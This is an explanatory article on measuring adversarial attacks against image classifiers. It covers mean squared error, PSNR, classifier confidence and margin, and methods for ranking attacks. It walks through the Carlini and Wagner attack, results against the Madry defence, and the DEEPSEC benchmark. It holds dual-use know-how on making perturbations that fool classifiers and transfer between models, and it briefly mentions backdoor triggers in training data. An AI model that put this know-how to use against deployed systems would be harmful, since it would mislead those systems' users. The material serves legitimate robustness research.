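# Mean squared error and classifier confidence as joint measures of how well an adversarial image hides and how well it fools

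## What the two measures are and how they can be combined

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a machine learning model misclassifies it. Most research on the subject concerns image classifiers, which take in a picture's pixel values and return a label. In the best-known case, described in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered a photograph of a panda to fool GoogLeNet, a classifier built at Google. GoogLeNet labelled the original photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After the researchers added a faint pattern of noise, it labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though the two pictures look the same to a person. The noise alone looks like coloured static, and GoogLeNet labelled it "nematode" with 8.2% confidence.

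Researchers call such a pattern a perturbation: the pixel-by-pixel difference between the altered image and the original. Goodfellow and his co-authors worked out, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the classifier's error, and moved every value by the same small amount in the harmful direction:

perturbation = ε × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its true label, θ the classifier's parameters and J the error that training is meant to reduce. The gradient ∇ₓ J gives the direction in which to change each pixel value, and ε sets the size of the change. For the panda, ε was 0.007, about the smallest change that an 8-bit image can record. According to *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), the change is too small for a standard 8-bit PNG file to store.

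A change this faint can work because its effects add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, changing every input by ε, each with the right sign, shifts the output by ε × m × n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 pixel values, so changing each by 0.007 shifts the output by about a thousand times the average weight size. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in them too.

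The attacker has two aims, to fool the classifier and to escape notice. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) observe in their survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* that these aims often conflict, because stronger perturbations fool classifiers more often but are easier to see. Comparing attacks requires a number for each aim. A common choice is mean squared error for stealth and the classifier's confidence in the wrong label for effectiveness.

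### Mean squared error and related distances

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared differences between the pixel values of two images. It equals the sum of all the dᵢ² divided by n, where dᵢ is the difference in the i-th pixel value and n is the number of pixel values (height times width times three colour channels). The table gives the formulas for several other measures based on the same differences, and their values for a 224 by 224 colour image in which every pixel value moves by 8 of the 255 steps.

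| Measure | Formula | Pixels from 0 to 255 | Pixels from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | (Σ dᵢ²) / n | 64 | 0.00098 |
| Root-mean-square distortion | √MSE | 8 | 0.031 |
| L2 distance | √(Σ dᵢ²) = √(n × MSE) | 3,104 | 12.2 |
| L-infinity distance | largest absolute dᵢ | 8 | 0.031 |
| PSNR | 10 × log₁₀(MAX² / MSE) | 30.1 dB | 30.1 dB |

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses MSE on a logarithmic scale in decibels. A higher PSNR means the altered image is closer to the original. MAX is the largest value a pixel can take.

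The two columns describe the same pair of images. Squaring turns a factor of 255 between the pixel scales into a factor of 65,025 between the MSEs, so an MSE of 0.001 in one paper and 65 in another can be the same amount of change. PSNR is the same on both scales because MAX changes along with the pixels. L2 distance also depends on image size. The same 8-step change gives 12.2 on the large image but 1.74 on a 32 by 32 image, the size used in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection.

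MSE, L2 distance and PSNR always rank images of the same size in the same order, but L-infinity distance can rank them differently. For example, if an attacker changes every pixel value by 8 steps, the MSE is 64. Changing only 1% of the values by 80 steps each gives the same MSE, L2 distance and PSNR, but an L-infinity distance ten times as large.

A table in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) shows a real example of this reversal. The paper studies backdoor triggers, patterns that an attacker plants in training images so that the model learns to react to them, but the distances are calculated the same way as for adversarial images. On CIFAR-10 images, with pixels from 0 to 1, the BadNets trigger, which stamps a small patch on the image, has an MSE of 0.00264 and an L-infinity distance of 0.811. The Blend trigger, which faintly mixes a second picture into the whole image, has an MSE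 of 0.00801 and an L-infinity distance of 0.191. BadNets is closer to the original by MSE, but Blend is closer by L-infinity distance. The L2 and PSNR columns necessarily agree with MSE. BadNets has an L2 distance of 2.84 and a PSNR of 25.8 dB, against 4.92 and 21.0 dB for Blend.

Research on adversarial images has used squared error from the start. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which introduced the term "adversarial examples", reported root-mean-square distortion with pixels from 0 to 1. For AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, the average over 64 examples was 0.006508. Squaring this gives an MSE of 0.000042, or 2.75 with pixels from 0 to 255, and the corresponding PSNR is about 43.7 dB. The paper's networks for handwritten digits needed far larger changes, with average distortions from 0.058 to 0.14.

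The same experiments show that the size of a perturbation reveals little about its effect. Distortions of about 0.06 reduced the digit classifiers' accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, many times larger, left the digits barely readable to a person, but a classifier still got 51% of them right. Whether a change fools the classifier depends mainly on its direction, so a measure of size needs to be paired with a second measure.

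### Logits, confidence and margin

A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. If zᵢ is the logit of class i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Confidence is the probability that the classifier assigns to a class, which for an adversarial example is normally the wrong class it has chosen. The margin is the logit of the wrong class minus the highest logit among the other classes, so it is positive when the classifier chooses the wrong class.

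Take a classifier with only three classes, and suppose that four altered panda images all come out as "gibbon":

| Logit for panda | Logit for gibbon | Logit for nematode | Confidence in gibbon | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 93.6% | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 90.9% | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 99.7% | 6 |
| 2 | 14 | 1 | 99.999% | 12 |

For the image in the top row, exp(5) is 148.4 and the three exponentials add up to 158.5, which gives a confidence of 93.6%. Raising the nematode logit from 1 to 2 lowers the confidence but leaves the margin at 3, because confidence depends on all the classes and the margin only on the top two. Confidence saturates in the bottom half of the table, where doubling the margin from 6 to 12 adds only about a third of a percentage point. Two attacks that both reach "99.9%" may therefore have very different logits. A larger margin also tends to require a larger perturbation,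 as *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) notes for medical scans.

### Success rate, targets and transfer

Confidence is measured for a single image, while success rate is the share of attacked images that the classifier mislabels as the attacker intended. Papers often report average confidence alongside success rate, and one can be higher where the other is lower. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked classifiers of handwritten digits with ε at 0.25, a simple softmax classifier mislabelled 99.9% of the images with an average confidence of 79.3%. A deeper "maxout" network mislabelled fewer, 89.4%, but with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training a maxout network on adversarial examples cut its error rate to 17.9%, but its average confidence on the images it still got wrong was 81.4%, so the confidence figures alone would suggest that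 the defence had achieved rather little.

Averaging confidence over successful examples alone can also favor an attack that rarely works. An attack that works on one image in a hundred, with 99% confidence, has an average confidence of 99%. An attack that works on every image may well have a lower average because it includes the difficult images.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives the wrong label the attacker chose in advance. Szegedy and his co-authors, for example, used targeted attacks to make AlexNet label a set of unrelated pictures "ostrich". Every targeted success would also count as an untargeted one, but not the other way round, so the two kinds of success rate can't be meaningfully ranked together.

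An adversarial example made for one model may also fool another, which researchers call transfer. Transfer is important to attackers who cannot inspect their target and have to build their examples on a substitute. Szegedy and colleagues tested it by training digit classifiers on separate halves of a dataset. Adversarial examples for one network fooled it every time. They fooled a network of a different design, trained on the same half, 26.2% of the time, and a network trained on the other half 5.9% of the time. When the researchers increased the average distortion from 0.062 to 0.1, these two rates rose to 98% and 43%, while random noise of that size caused errors of under 3%. An attack can therefore look much stronger simply because it changes the image more, which is a good reason not to compare attacks on effectiveness alone.

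### Four ways to rank attacks on two measures

With two numbers for each attack there is no ranking until someone decides how to combine them. Consider four invented attacks on the same images, with MSE measured on pixels from 0 to 255:

| Attack | MSE | PSNR | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 42.1 dB | 60% |
| B | 20 | 35.1 dB | 90% |
| C | 60 | 30.3 dB | 99% |
| D | 90 | 28.6 dB | 99% |

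**One option is to cap one measure and score the other.** If the rules allow an MSE of at most 10, only A qualifies, so A wins. B wins with a cap of 25, and C wins with a cap of 60. The constraint can also be on effectiveness. Minimum-norm attacks require only that the classifier get the image wrong, and they search for the smallest perturbation that achieves this. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) uses these attacks to estimate a model's robustness. The distance such a search returns is an upper limit on the true minimum, since a better search might find a smaller perturbation.

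Much of the literature caps L-infinity distance, often at 16 of the 255 steps, but MSE can still vary widely under this cap. A perturbation that moves every value by the full 16 steps has an MSE of 256, while one that moves only a few values that far has an MSE near zero. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, found that using a fixed cap can change which attack looks better. At a fixed cap, attacks that transfer well look worse than a plain baseline because they push many pixel values to the limit and leave visible speckle. When the researchers varied the cap from 2 to 32 steps and compared attacks at equal success rates, the stronger attacks had better image quality on almost all measures, because they could match the weaker attacks' success rates with a smaller cap.

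**A weighted sum** combines the two measures into one score, for example confidence in percentage points minus half the MSE. The scores are then 58 for A, 80 for B, 69 for C and 54 for D, so B wins. The winner depends on the weight given to MSE. C would win with a weight below 0.225, and A would win with a weight above 1.875. The winner also depends on the units. If MSE is measured on pixels from 0 to 1 and the weight stays at 0.5, the MSE term almost vanishes and C wins. C also wins if MSE is replaced with PSNR and each decibel adds one point, even though PSNR ranks the four attacks in the same order of stealth. Changing the units or switching to PSNR doesn't affect the results of the other three methods, provided that any cap is converted along with the measure.

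In *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026) considered such a weighted sum for single noise patterns that fool a classifier on many images. They used MSE to measure "perturbation visibility" and misclassification to measure "attack intensity". They decided against the sum, partly because good weights are hard to find and partly because a weighted sum can miss reasonable compromises. For example, if invented attack B reached only 65% confidence, it would need a weight below 0.3125 to beat A and a weight above 0.85 to beat C. No weight would select B, even though it would still be more effective than A and stealthier than C. Wang and colleagues instead used a soft cap on visibility. They penalize only perturbations that exceed the cap, and they tighten it as the search goes on.

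**One method ranks images by one measure and breaks ties with the other.** If confidence comes first, C and D tie at 99%, and C wins because its MSE is lower. An image with less than the top confidence can't win, however well it hides. The result also depends on rounding. If the exact values were 99.1% for C and 99.4% for D, ranking to one decimal place would leave no tie, and D would win despite having the largest MSE of the four. Ties are rare on a finely graded scale, so the second measure is rarely used.

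One way to combine the two measures is to keep the **Pareto front**, the set of results that no other result dominates. One attack dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. C dominates D because it has the same confidence and a lower MSE. Nothing dominates A, B or C, so these three form the front. *MOS-Attack* (2025) uses "Pareto front" only for the pairs of measured values and calls the solutions behind them the "Pareto set". This method needs no weight or cap, but it does not pick a winner among A, B and C.

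A full ranking requires another rule. The search procedure in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) sorts 50 candidate images into successive fronts at each step. For adversarial attacks, it then orders the candidates within each front at random to keep the search from settling too early on one type of attack. A whole front can also be scored at once, for example by its hypervolume, the area it covers.

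Of the same four attacks, A, B and C have thus each ranked first, and slightly different rounding would have put D first too. A published ranking is hard to interpret without its combining rule, and for a weighted sum the reader also needs the pixel scale.

### The two assumptions behind the ranking

All four methods take the measures as given. Using the result to rank attacks also requires assuming that a person will not notice a change with low MSE and that high confidence means a strong attack.

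The assumption about MSE is sometimes stated explicitly. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), two images with a small L2 or L-infinity distortion "will appear visually identical". This is hard to dispute for very small values, since an MSE of zero means that the images are the same. But MSE does not depend on where in the image the changes are. Moving the same pixel differences from a patch of grass to a clear sky leaves the MSE unchanged. Dai and colleagues hold that closeness in such distances is not enough to establish that two images look alike, so they report a range of image-quality measures. Panebianco et al. (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, go further and have people judge how altered an image looks.

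Confidence became linked with an attack's strength partly through work on transfer. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner proposed using high-confidence adversarial examples to test whether an attack also works on another model. Intuitively, an image well past the boundary between two classes in one model is more likely to be past it in another. Panebianco et al. similarly measure how well adversarial examples withstand image compression by counting those whose confidence falls below a threshold afterwards.

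But confidence depends on the classifier as well as the image. Goodfellow and colleagues also attacked a radial basis function network, whose outputs fall towards zero far from its training data. It mislabelled 55.4% of the adversarial digits, with an average confidence of 1.2% in its mistakes. A softmax classifier's confidence also depends on the scale of its logits. Doubling the logits in the top row of the gibbon table, from 2, 5 and 1 to 4, 10 and 2, raises the confidence from 93.6% to 99.7%. If all of a classifier's logits were doubled, the same attack would score higher even though every image would keep its label.

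## The Carlini and Wagner attack: what extra confidence costs in distortion

Some attacks let the attacker choose in advance how far the wrong class should lead the others, which makes it possible to measure how much distortion extra confidence adds. The best known is the L2 attack that Carlini and Wagner published in 2016. They built it to test defensive distillation, a training method that had seemed to cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their attack succeeded on every image they tried, with or without the defence.

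### The objective and the search

The attacker starts with an image x and a chosen wrong class t, and wants the smallest perturbation δ that makes the classifier answer t. This is hard to solve directly, because a label either changes or doesn't, and an unchanged label gives no hint of which way to move. Carlini and Wagner replaced the requirement with a penalty that falls gradually as t gains on the other classes:

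minimize ‖δ‖² + c × f(x + δ), keeping every pixel value of x + δ between 0 and 1

f(x′) = max(highest logit among the other classes − logit of t, −κ)

The first term is the squared L2 distance, which is MSE times the number of pixel values. The second is the misclassification term, weighted by c. The difference of logits inside it is the negative of the margin, so this term falls as the margin grows, until the margin reaches the target κ (kappa). After that, it stays at −κ, and only a smaller perturbation can lower the total. Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0 for their main results, so the wrong class's logit only had to equal the highest logit among the other classes.

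If c is too small, the search leaves the image almost unchanged and the attack fails. Raising c too far makes the first steps move too quickly towards the wrong class, and the final perturbation is larger than necessary. On MNIST, a standard set of 28 by 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, but with more distortion. Carlini and Wagner therefore searched for the smallest c that works by repeatedly narrowing the range. When they compared versions of the attack, they tried 20 values of c per image and ran 10,000 steps of gradient descent for each value. This search turns the weighted sum into a constrained problem, in which the attack minimizes MSE while requiring the margin to reach κ.

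The penalty uses logits because probabilities work badly. Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f on MNIST. With randomly chosen target classes, three versions based on softmax probabilities succeeded on only 44% to 55% of the images, while the logit version succeeded on all of them. Near the original image, small changes barely affect the probability of the target class, so c must be enormous for the search to start making progress (about a million, on average, for one of these versions). Slightly farther away, small changes affect the probability strongly, and the same c makes the search greedy.

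With κ = 0 and random targets, the average L2 distance was 1.76 on MNIST, 0.33 on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. On a pixel scale of 0 to 255, images at exactly these distances have MSEs of about 257, 2.3 and 0.22. Fooling the ImageNet classifier thus took less than a thousandth of the MSE needed to fool the MNIST digit classifier.

### The price of margin in a linear classifier

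A linear classifier with two classes shows how the required distortion depends on κ. For an image x, the wrong class's logit minus the right class's logit is w·x + b, where the vector w holds one weight per pixel value and b is a constant. For the original image this difference is −m, so the right class's logit is larger by m. A perturbation δ changes the difference by w·δ, so raising it to κ requires w·δ = m + κ.

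For a perturbation of a given length, w·δ is largest when δ points in the same direction as w, and it then equals ‖w‖ × ‖δ‖. The shortest perturbation that suffices is therefore

δ = (m + κ) w / ‖w‖²

Its L2 distance is (m + κ) / ‖w‖, and its MSE is (m + κ)² / (n‖w‖²), where n is the number of pixel values. The smallest weight c that produces it is 2(m + κ) / ‖w‖². With two classes, the confidence at margin κ is 1 / (1 + exp(−κ)), whatever the image. MSE thus grows with the square of m + κ while confidence flattens out. For an image with m = 4:

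| κ | Confidence | Relative MSE, (m + κ)² | Extra MSE per percentage point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 16 | |
| 2 | 88.1% | 36 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 64 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 144 | 45 |

Going from κ = 4 to κ = 8 more than doubles the MSE and adds less than two percentage points of confidence. The choice of κ can therefore decide where an attack ranks, even on the same image. If the score is confidence in percentage points minus half the relative MSE, κ = 2 scores highest of the four settings, with 70 points, and κ = 8 scores lowest, with 28. If confidence comes first and MSE only breaks ties, κ = 8 ranks first.

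### Where real networks depart from the linear case

Neural networks are fairly close to linear over short distances. Carlini and Wagner took the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, blended each one gradually into its adversarial version, and tracked the logit of the target class. It rose almost in a straight line, with a correlation above 0.9. This supports the formula for small κ. But the margin also depends on the highest logit among the other classes, and which class has it may change along the way. A larger κ also means a longer path, over which the logits can curve more.

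With ten classes, a margin of 2 can correspond to a confidence anywhere from 45% to 88%, depending on how close the other classes' scores are to the runner-up's. Pixel limits also increase the distortion needed. The background of an MNIST digit is already fully black, so an attack that would benefit from darkening it has to make less effective changes elsewhere.

The same κ can also require very different amounts of extra distortion in different networks. Defensive distillation divides the logits by a "temperature" during training and drops the division afterwards, which leaves the finished network with much larger logits. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of an image's logits added up to 482 on average in a network distilled at a temperature of 100, against 5.8 without distillation. In the linear formula with m = 4, raising κ from 0 to 20 makes the L2 distance six times as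 large. If all logits are 100 times larger, m is 400 and the same increase in κ adds only 5% to the distance.

### Why an attacker might pay for margin

At κ = 0 the wrong class is barely ahead, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that a slight further change may undo the misclassification. Some attackers need a margin for this reason alone. *Explainability and Adversarial Robustness for RNNs* (2019) adapts the attack to fool a detector of malicious network traffic, and requires a margin of 0.2 because the network between attacker and victim adds noise to the timing of the data. That margin corresponds to a confidence of 55%, which agrees with the two-class formula.

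The main reason to accept more distortion for higher confidence is transfer to other models. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) compares attacks that make the smallest sufficient change with attacks that maximise confidence within a fixed distance, and favours the latter for transfer. Its linear approximation helps to explain why. If an attacker builds a perturbation of length ε on a substitute model, the target model's loss rises by about ε × ‖g‖ × cos θ, where g is the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. When the gradients point in somewhat different directions, the perturbation raises the target's loss by less, but a larger ε can compensate.

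Suppose two linear classifiers have weight vectors of equal length, separated by an angle θ, and the same original margin m. An adversarial example made for one transfers to the other when (m + κ) × cos θ is greater than m. With m = 4 and cos θ = 0.5, κ must exceed 4, which requires four times the MSE needed at κ = 0. With cos θ = 0.25, κ must exceed 12, which requires sixteen times the MSE. This approximation ignores pixel limits and is reliable only for small perturbations or models with little curvature.

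Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks, each on half of the training data. They made adversarial examples on one network, tried them on the other, and raised the confidence parameter κ from 0 to 40. The success rate climbed linearly until κ reached about 20 and then levelled off near 100%. When they trained the second network with defensive distillation, success reached 100% only at κ = 40. They recommended that anyone proposing a defence show that high-confidence examples from an undefended model fail against it. They did not report how much distortion each value of κ required.

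In *EAD*, Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017) repeated the transfer test on a distilled MNIST network. The Carlini and Wagner attack reached its highest success rate, 87.4%, at κ = 40. Their own attack, EAD, reached 98.6% at κ = 50. EAD is the Carlini and Wagner attack with an added penalty on L1 distance, the sum of the absolute pixel differences, which favours changing fewer pixels by larger amounts. For both attacks, success fell when κ became too large. Chen and colleagues suggest that the search may then fail to find any image with the required margin.

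A very large margin may also make an attack easier to detect. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019) proposes identifying "over-optimized" adversarial examples with a threshold on their logits.

### Confidence settings against the Madry model

*Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (Sharma and Chen, 2017) reports success and distortion at several values of κ. Sharma and Chen attacked an MNIST classifier that the Madry Lab had trained on adversarial examples to make it robust. The lab had invited attacks that changed no pixel value by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, but Sharma and Chen dropped this limit. They made adversarial examples from 1,000 test digits using a set of three undefended networks, then tried them on the Madry model.

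Sharma and Chen compared the Carlini and Wagner attack and EAD with two attacks that have no κ. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a random point near the image and takes many small steps using the sign of the gradient, staying within an L-infinity cap. The iterative fast gradient method (I-FGM) does the same but starts from the image itself. For these two attacks, they reported the smallest cap that gave the highest success rate. The table shows their untargeted results, with distances averaged over successful examples. The MSE column is the average L2 distance squared, then divided by 784, the number of pixels. This somewhat understates the true average MSE.

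| Attack | κ | Success rate | L2 distance | MSE (pixels from 0 to 1) | L-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 10 | 4.9% | 1.70 | 0.004 | 0.42 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 30 | 71.3% | 3.70 | 0.017 | 0.76 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 50 | 99.1% | 5.60 | 0.040 | 0.94 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 70 | 99.0% | 8.10 | 0.084 | 0.99 |
| EAD | 10 | 39.9% | 2.64 | 0.009 | 0.80 |
| EAD | 30 | 94.5% | 4.19 | 0.022 | 0.97 |
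| EAD | 50 | 99.6% | 5.84 | 0.043 | 1.00 |
| EAD | 70 | 99.8% | 7.72 | 0.076 | 1.00 |
| I-FGM | none | 99.8% | 10.66 | 0.145 | 0.90 |
| PGD | none | 99.9% | 13.27 | 0.225 | 0.80 |

For the Carlini and Wagner attack, raising the confidence parameter κ from 10 to 50 multiplied the MSE by about eleven and increased the success rate from 4.9% to 99.1%. Although a ranking by confidence would have put κ = 70 first, raising κ from 50 to 70 doubled the MSE without improving the success rate. In the targeted version of the test, the same increase reduced the success rate from 92.9% to 34.8%.

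Comparing the two attacks at the same κ can also mislead. EAD had the higher success rate at every setting, but up to κ = 50 it also had the larger L2 distance, so neither attack was better on both measures in that range.

Sharma and Chen also made examples on a single undefended network. In the targeted version, the Carlini and Wagner examples had average L2 distances of 1.11, 3.24, 5.46 and 7.50 at the same four values of κ. These distances lie nearly on a straight line, as the linear formula predicts, but they are weak evidence for it. At κ = 10 the success rate was 0.1%, so the average comes from one digit out of 1,000. Digits that transfer at such a low setting are probably unusually easy to attack. Extending the line back to κ = 0 gives a distance of about 0.05, whereas Carlini and Wagner needed 1.76 on their own MNIST network. A fairer test would measure the same images at every setting,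 including images that fail to transfer. The DEEPSEC benchmark, covered in the next section, includes averages for κ at 0 and 20.

Sharma and Chen mainly argued that L-infinity distance, which PGD caps, does not reliably indicate how distorted an image looks. They compared EAD digits made with κ = 10, which had an average L-infinity distance of 0.8, with PGD digits made with a cap of 0.8. The EAD digits looked only slightly altered, while noise covered the PGD digits. Even with the cap at 0.3, PGD left obvious noise, and the examples they pictured failed to transfer. L2 distance agreed better with what they saw, since the PGD digits had about 25 times the MSE of the EAD digits at an L-infinity distance of 0.8. They judged the distortion themselves from a few digits, without a panel of viewers.

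MSE did not always match what Chen and colleagues saw. When they attacked an ImageNet classifier with κ = 0, EAD's perturbations had about five times the MSE of Carlini and Wagner's, but the team judged the images from both attacks visually indistinguishable from the originals.

### NewtonFool and confidence in the true class

An attack can also be scored by how much it lowers the classifier's confidence in the true class. Jang, Wu and Jha (2017), in *Objective Metrics and Gradient Descent Algorithms for Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, built NewtonFool around this idea. At each step, the attack uses the gradient to estimate how quickly the true class's probability will fall, and moves the image in the direction that lowers it fastest. In the experiments, a step could not exceed 1% of the original image's L2 norm or aim to bring the probability below 1 divided by the number of classes,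 the value for a random guess.

Jang and colleagues attacked 5,000 MNIST digits and 1,200 images from GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes. Every attack succeeded. Average confidence in the true class fell from 92.6% to 40.0% on the digits and from 89.6% to 24.5% on the signs.

With two classes, this score determines the confidence in the wrong class, because the two probabilities add up to 1. With more classes, it only limits the range of that confidence, because a successful attack must give the wrong class more confidence than the true class, and the two together cannot exceed 100%. The average confidence in the wrong label was therefore between 40% and 60% on the digits, and between 24.5% and 75.5% on the signs. An attack can score well by lowering confidence in the true class without giving any other class high confidence. That may be enough for an attacker who wants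 a stop sign to go unrecognized, but not for one who wants it classified as a particular other sign.

Jang and colleagues measured stealth in three ways other than MSE. They counted the edges that a standard edge detector found before and after the attack, measured the fine-detail part of the perturbation, and compared descriptions of local shape that object detectors use. These measures can rank attacks differently. On the first of their six traffic signs, the edge detector found an average of 13.7 edges in the originals, 18.9 after the one-step sign attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, and 15.0 after JSMA, an attack that concentrates its changes on a few influential pixels. JSMA looks stealthier by this count, but its fine-detail score was worse, at 55.0 against 46.9 for the sign attack. NewtonFool beat both attacks on both measures, with 14.7 edges and a fine-detail score of 9.0.

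### What later attacks changed

The success rates in this section are dated. Carlini and Wagner's results showed that defensive distillation was not a strong defence, and testing against iterative attacks like theirs soon became standard. The Madry defence lasted longer. In 2018, *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* still described it as the only one shown to be somewhat robust. Sharma and Chen's near-perfect success rates don't contradict this, because their examples went far beyond the cap of 0.3 for which the lab had trained the model. When they retrained it with a cap of 0.4, its accuracy on unaltered digits fell from 98% to 11%, about the same as guessing.

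Later work also reduced the computation needed for the search. Carlini and Wagner's comparison had taken up to 200,000 gradient steps per image. The 2018 paper's own attack makes L2 attacks more efficient by handling the direction and length of the perturbation separately. Searches for the smallest sufficient perturbation remain in use, as in *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), and Dai and colleagues were still studying the extra distortion needed for transfer that same year.

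## DEEPSEC: sixteen attacks scored on confidence and distortion

Researchers often test a new attack on their own choice of models, images and settings, which makes results from different papers hard to compare. To make comparison easier, Ling, Ji and colleagues (2019) wrote their own versions of 16 attacks and 13 defences for *DEEPSEC*. They ran all the attacks on the same images and classifiers and scored each attack on ten measures, including the size of the perturbation and the classifier's confidence in the wrong class.

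### The images and the measures

DEEPSEC covers MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. For CIFAR-10, Ling and colleagues trained a ResNet-20, a small image classifier with 20 layers, and selected 1,000 images that it classified correctly, so mistakes it would have made anyway don't count as successful attacks. Eight of the attacks are untargeted and eight are targeted.

Six of the ten measures bear on stealth and effectiveness:

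| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Success rate | Share of the 1,000 images that the classifier mislabels as the attacker intended |
| Average confidence in the wrong class | Probability the classifier gives the wrong class it has chosen |
| Average confidence in the true class | Probability the classifier still gives the right class |
| Average Lp distortion | L0 distance (the number of changed pixel values), L2 distance and L-infinity distance |
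| Average SSIM | Structural similarity to the original, where 1 means identical |
| Perturbation sensitivity distance | Sum of the pixel changes, each divided by the standard deviation of the pixels around it |

All of these except the success rate are averages over successful examples only. The other four measures are the gap between the wrong class's probability and the next highest, how well the examples survive blurring, how well they survive image compression, and computing time.

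MSE ignores where in the image a change is. Perturbation sensitivity distance accounts for location by dividing the size of each change by the standard deviation of the surrounding pixel values. A change of 4 steps adds 2 to the distance in a patch of clear sky with a standard deviation of 2, but only 0.2 in a patch of grass with a standard deviation of 20. SSIM also depends on the surroundings of each change, and a later section describes how well it matches what viewers notice.

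### What extra confidence cost

Two of the attacks show the trade-off between confidence and distortion clearly because Ling and colleagues ran each at two strengths. They ran the Carlini and Wagner attack with the required margin κ set to 0 and to 20. They ran the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues used on the panda, with pixel changes of 0.1 and 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The MSE and PSNR columns below are calculated from the average L2 distance and the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image (3,072).

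| Attack | Setting | Confidence in the wrong class | L2 distance | MSE (pixels from 0 to 255) | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | κ = 0 | 39.3% | 0.112 | 0.27 | 53.9 dB |
| Carlini and Wagner | κ = 20 | 100.0% | 0.279 | 1.65 | 46.0 dB |
| FGSM | step of 0.1 | 74.3% | 5.423 | 622 | 20.2 dB |
| FGSM | step of 0.2 | 87.3% | 10.596 | 2,377 | 14.4 dB |

Raising κ from 0 to 20 in the Carlini and Wagner attack added about 61 percentage points of confidence and multiplied the MSE by about six. Doubling the FGSM step added 13 points and nearly quadrupled the MSE. Even with the smaller step, FGSM's MSE was nearly 400 times that of the Carlini and Wagner attack at κ = 20.

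The confidence figures for the Carlini and Wagner attack mostly reflect the choice of κ. At κ = 0, the search stops when the wrong class ties with the runner-up, so its probability can barely exceed 50%. The average is 39.3%, which with a tie leaves about 21% for the other eight classes. At κ = 20, with ten classes, the confidence cannot fall below 99.999998%. κ = 10 would guarantee 99.96%, which also rounds to 100.0%. If the L2 distance grows linearly with κ, as it does for a linear classifier, κ = 10 would have given the same rounded score with about half the MSE.

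The perturbations at κ = 0 are also so small that they might be lost when the image is saved as an ordinary file. Their root-mean-square size is about half of one step on the 0 to 255 scale, and rounding to whole steps removes any change smaller than half a step. Because the attack leaves no margin, losing part of the perturbation could restore the original label.

The L2 column needs a correction before anyone compares it with other work, because its numbers do not fit Ling and colleagues' formula. The formula divides each distance by the norm of the original image, so an average of 5.423 would mean that the perturbation was more than five times as large as the image. Without the division, 5.423 is about what one would expect. Moving all 3,072 pixel values by 0.1 gives an L2 distance of 5.54, and pixels already near black or white cannot always move the full step. The MSE column above is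 therefore calculated as if the distances were unnormalised.

### The Pareto fronts

Untargeted and targeted attacks need separate fronts. An untargeted attack can head for whichever wrong class is closest, so it tends to need less distortion for the same result. With average confidence in the wrong class as one measure and average L2 distance as the other, three untargeted attacks remain undominated:

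- DeepFool treats the classifier as if it were linear, estimates where the nearest class boundary lies, and stops as soon as the label changes. It has the lowest distortion and the lowest confidence of the three.
- OptMargin also looks for a small perturbation, but requires that images close to the adversarial example fool the classifier too. This pushes the example some way past the boundary.
- The basic iterative method (BIM) is the capped attack that Sharma and Chen called I-FGM. It has the highest confidence and the highest distortion of the three.

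The order reflects each attack's objective. DeepFool's is met once the label changes, while BIM's can keep improving until the perturbation reaches the cap. FGSM is not on the front at either setting.

Only two of the targeted results are undominated: box-constrained L-BFGS, which Szegedy and colleagues used in the first paper on adversarial examples, and the Carlini and Wagner attack at κ = 20. L-BFGS dominates the Carlini and Wagner attack at κ = 0, having done at least as well on both measures. This is surprising because Carlini and Wagner designed their attack to find very small perturbations.

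The front also has few points at these settings. Ling and colleagues did not test values of κ between 0 and 20, which would probably have added several more. A front drawn from one or two settings per attack therefore depends a good deal on which settings the researchers chose.

### An attack that fails on most images can still score high confidence

LLC is FGSM aimed at the class with the lowest predicted probability. It succeeded on only 134 of the 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, but the classifier's average confidence in the wrong class was 76.8%. That is almost twice the average for the Carlini and Wagner attack at κ = 0, and higher than for FGSM with a step of 0.1.

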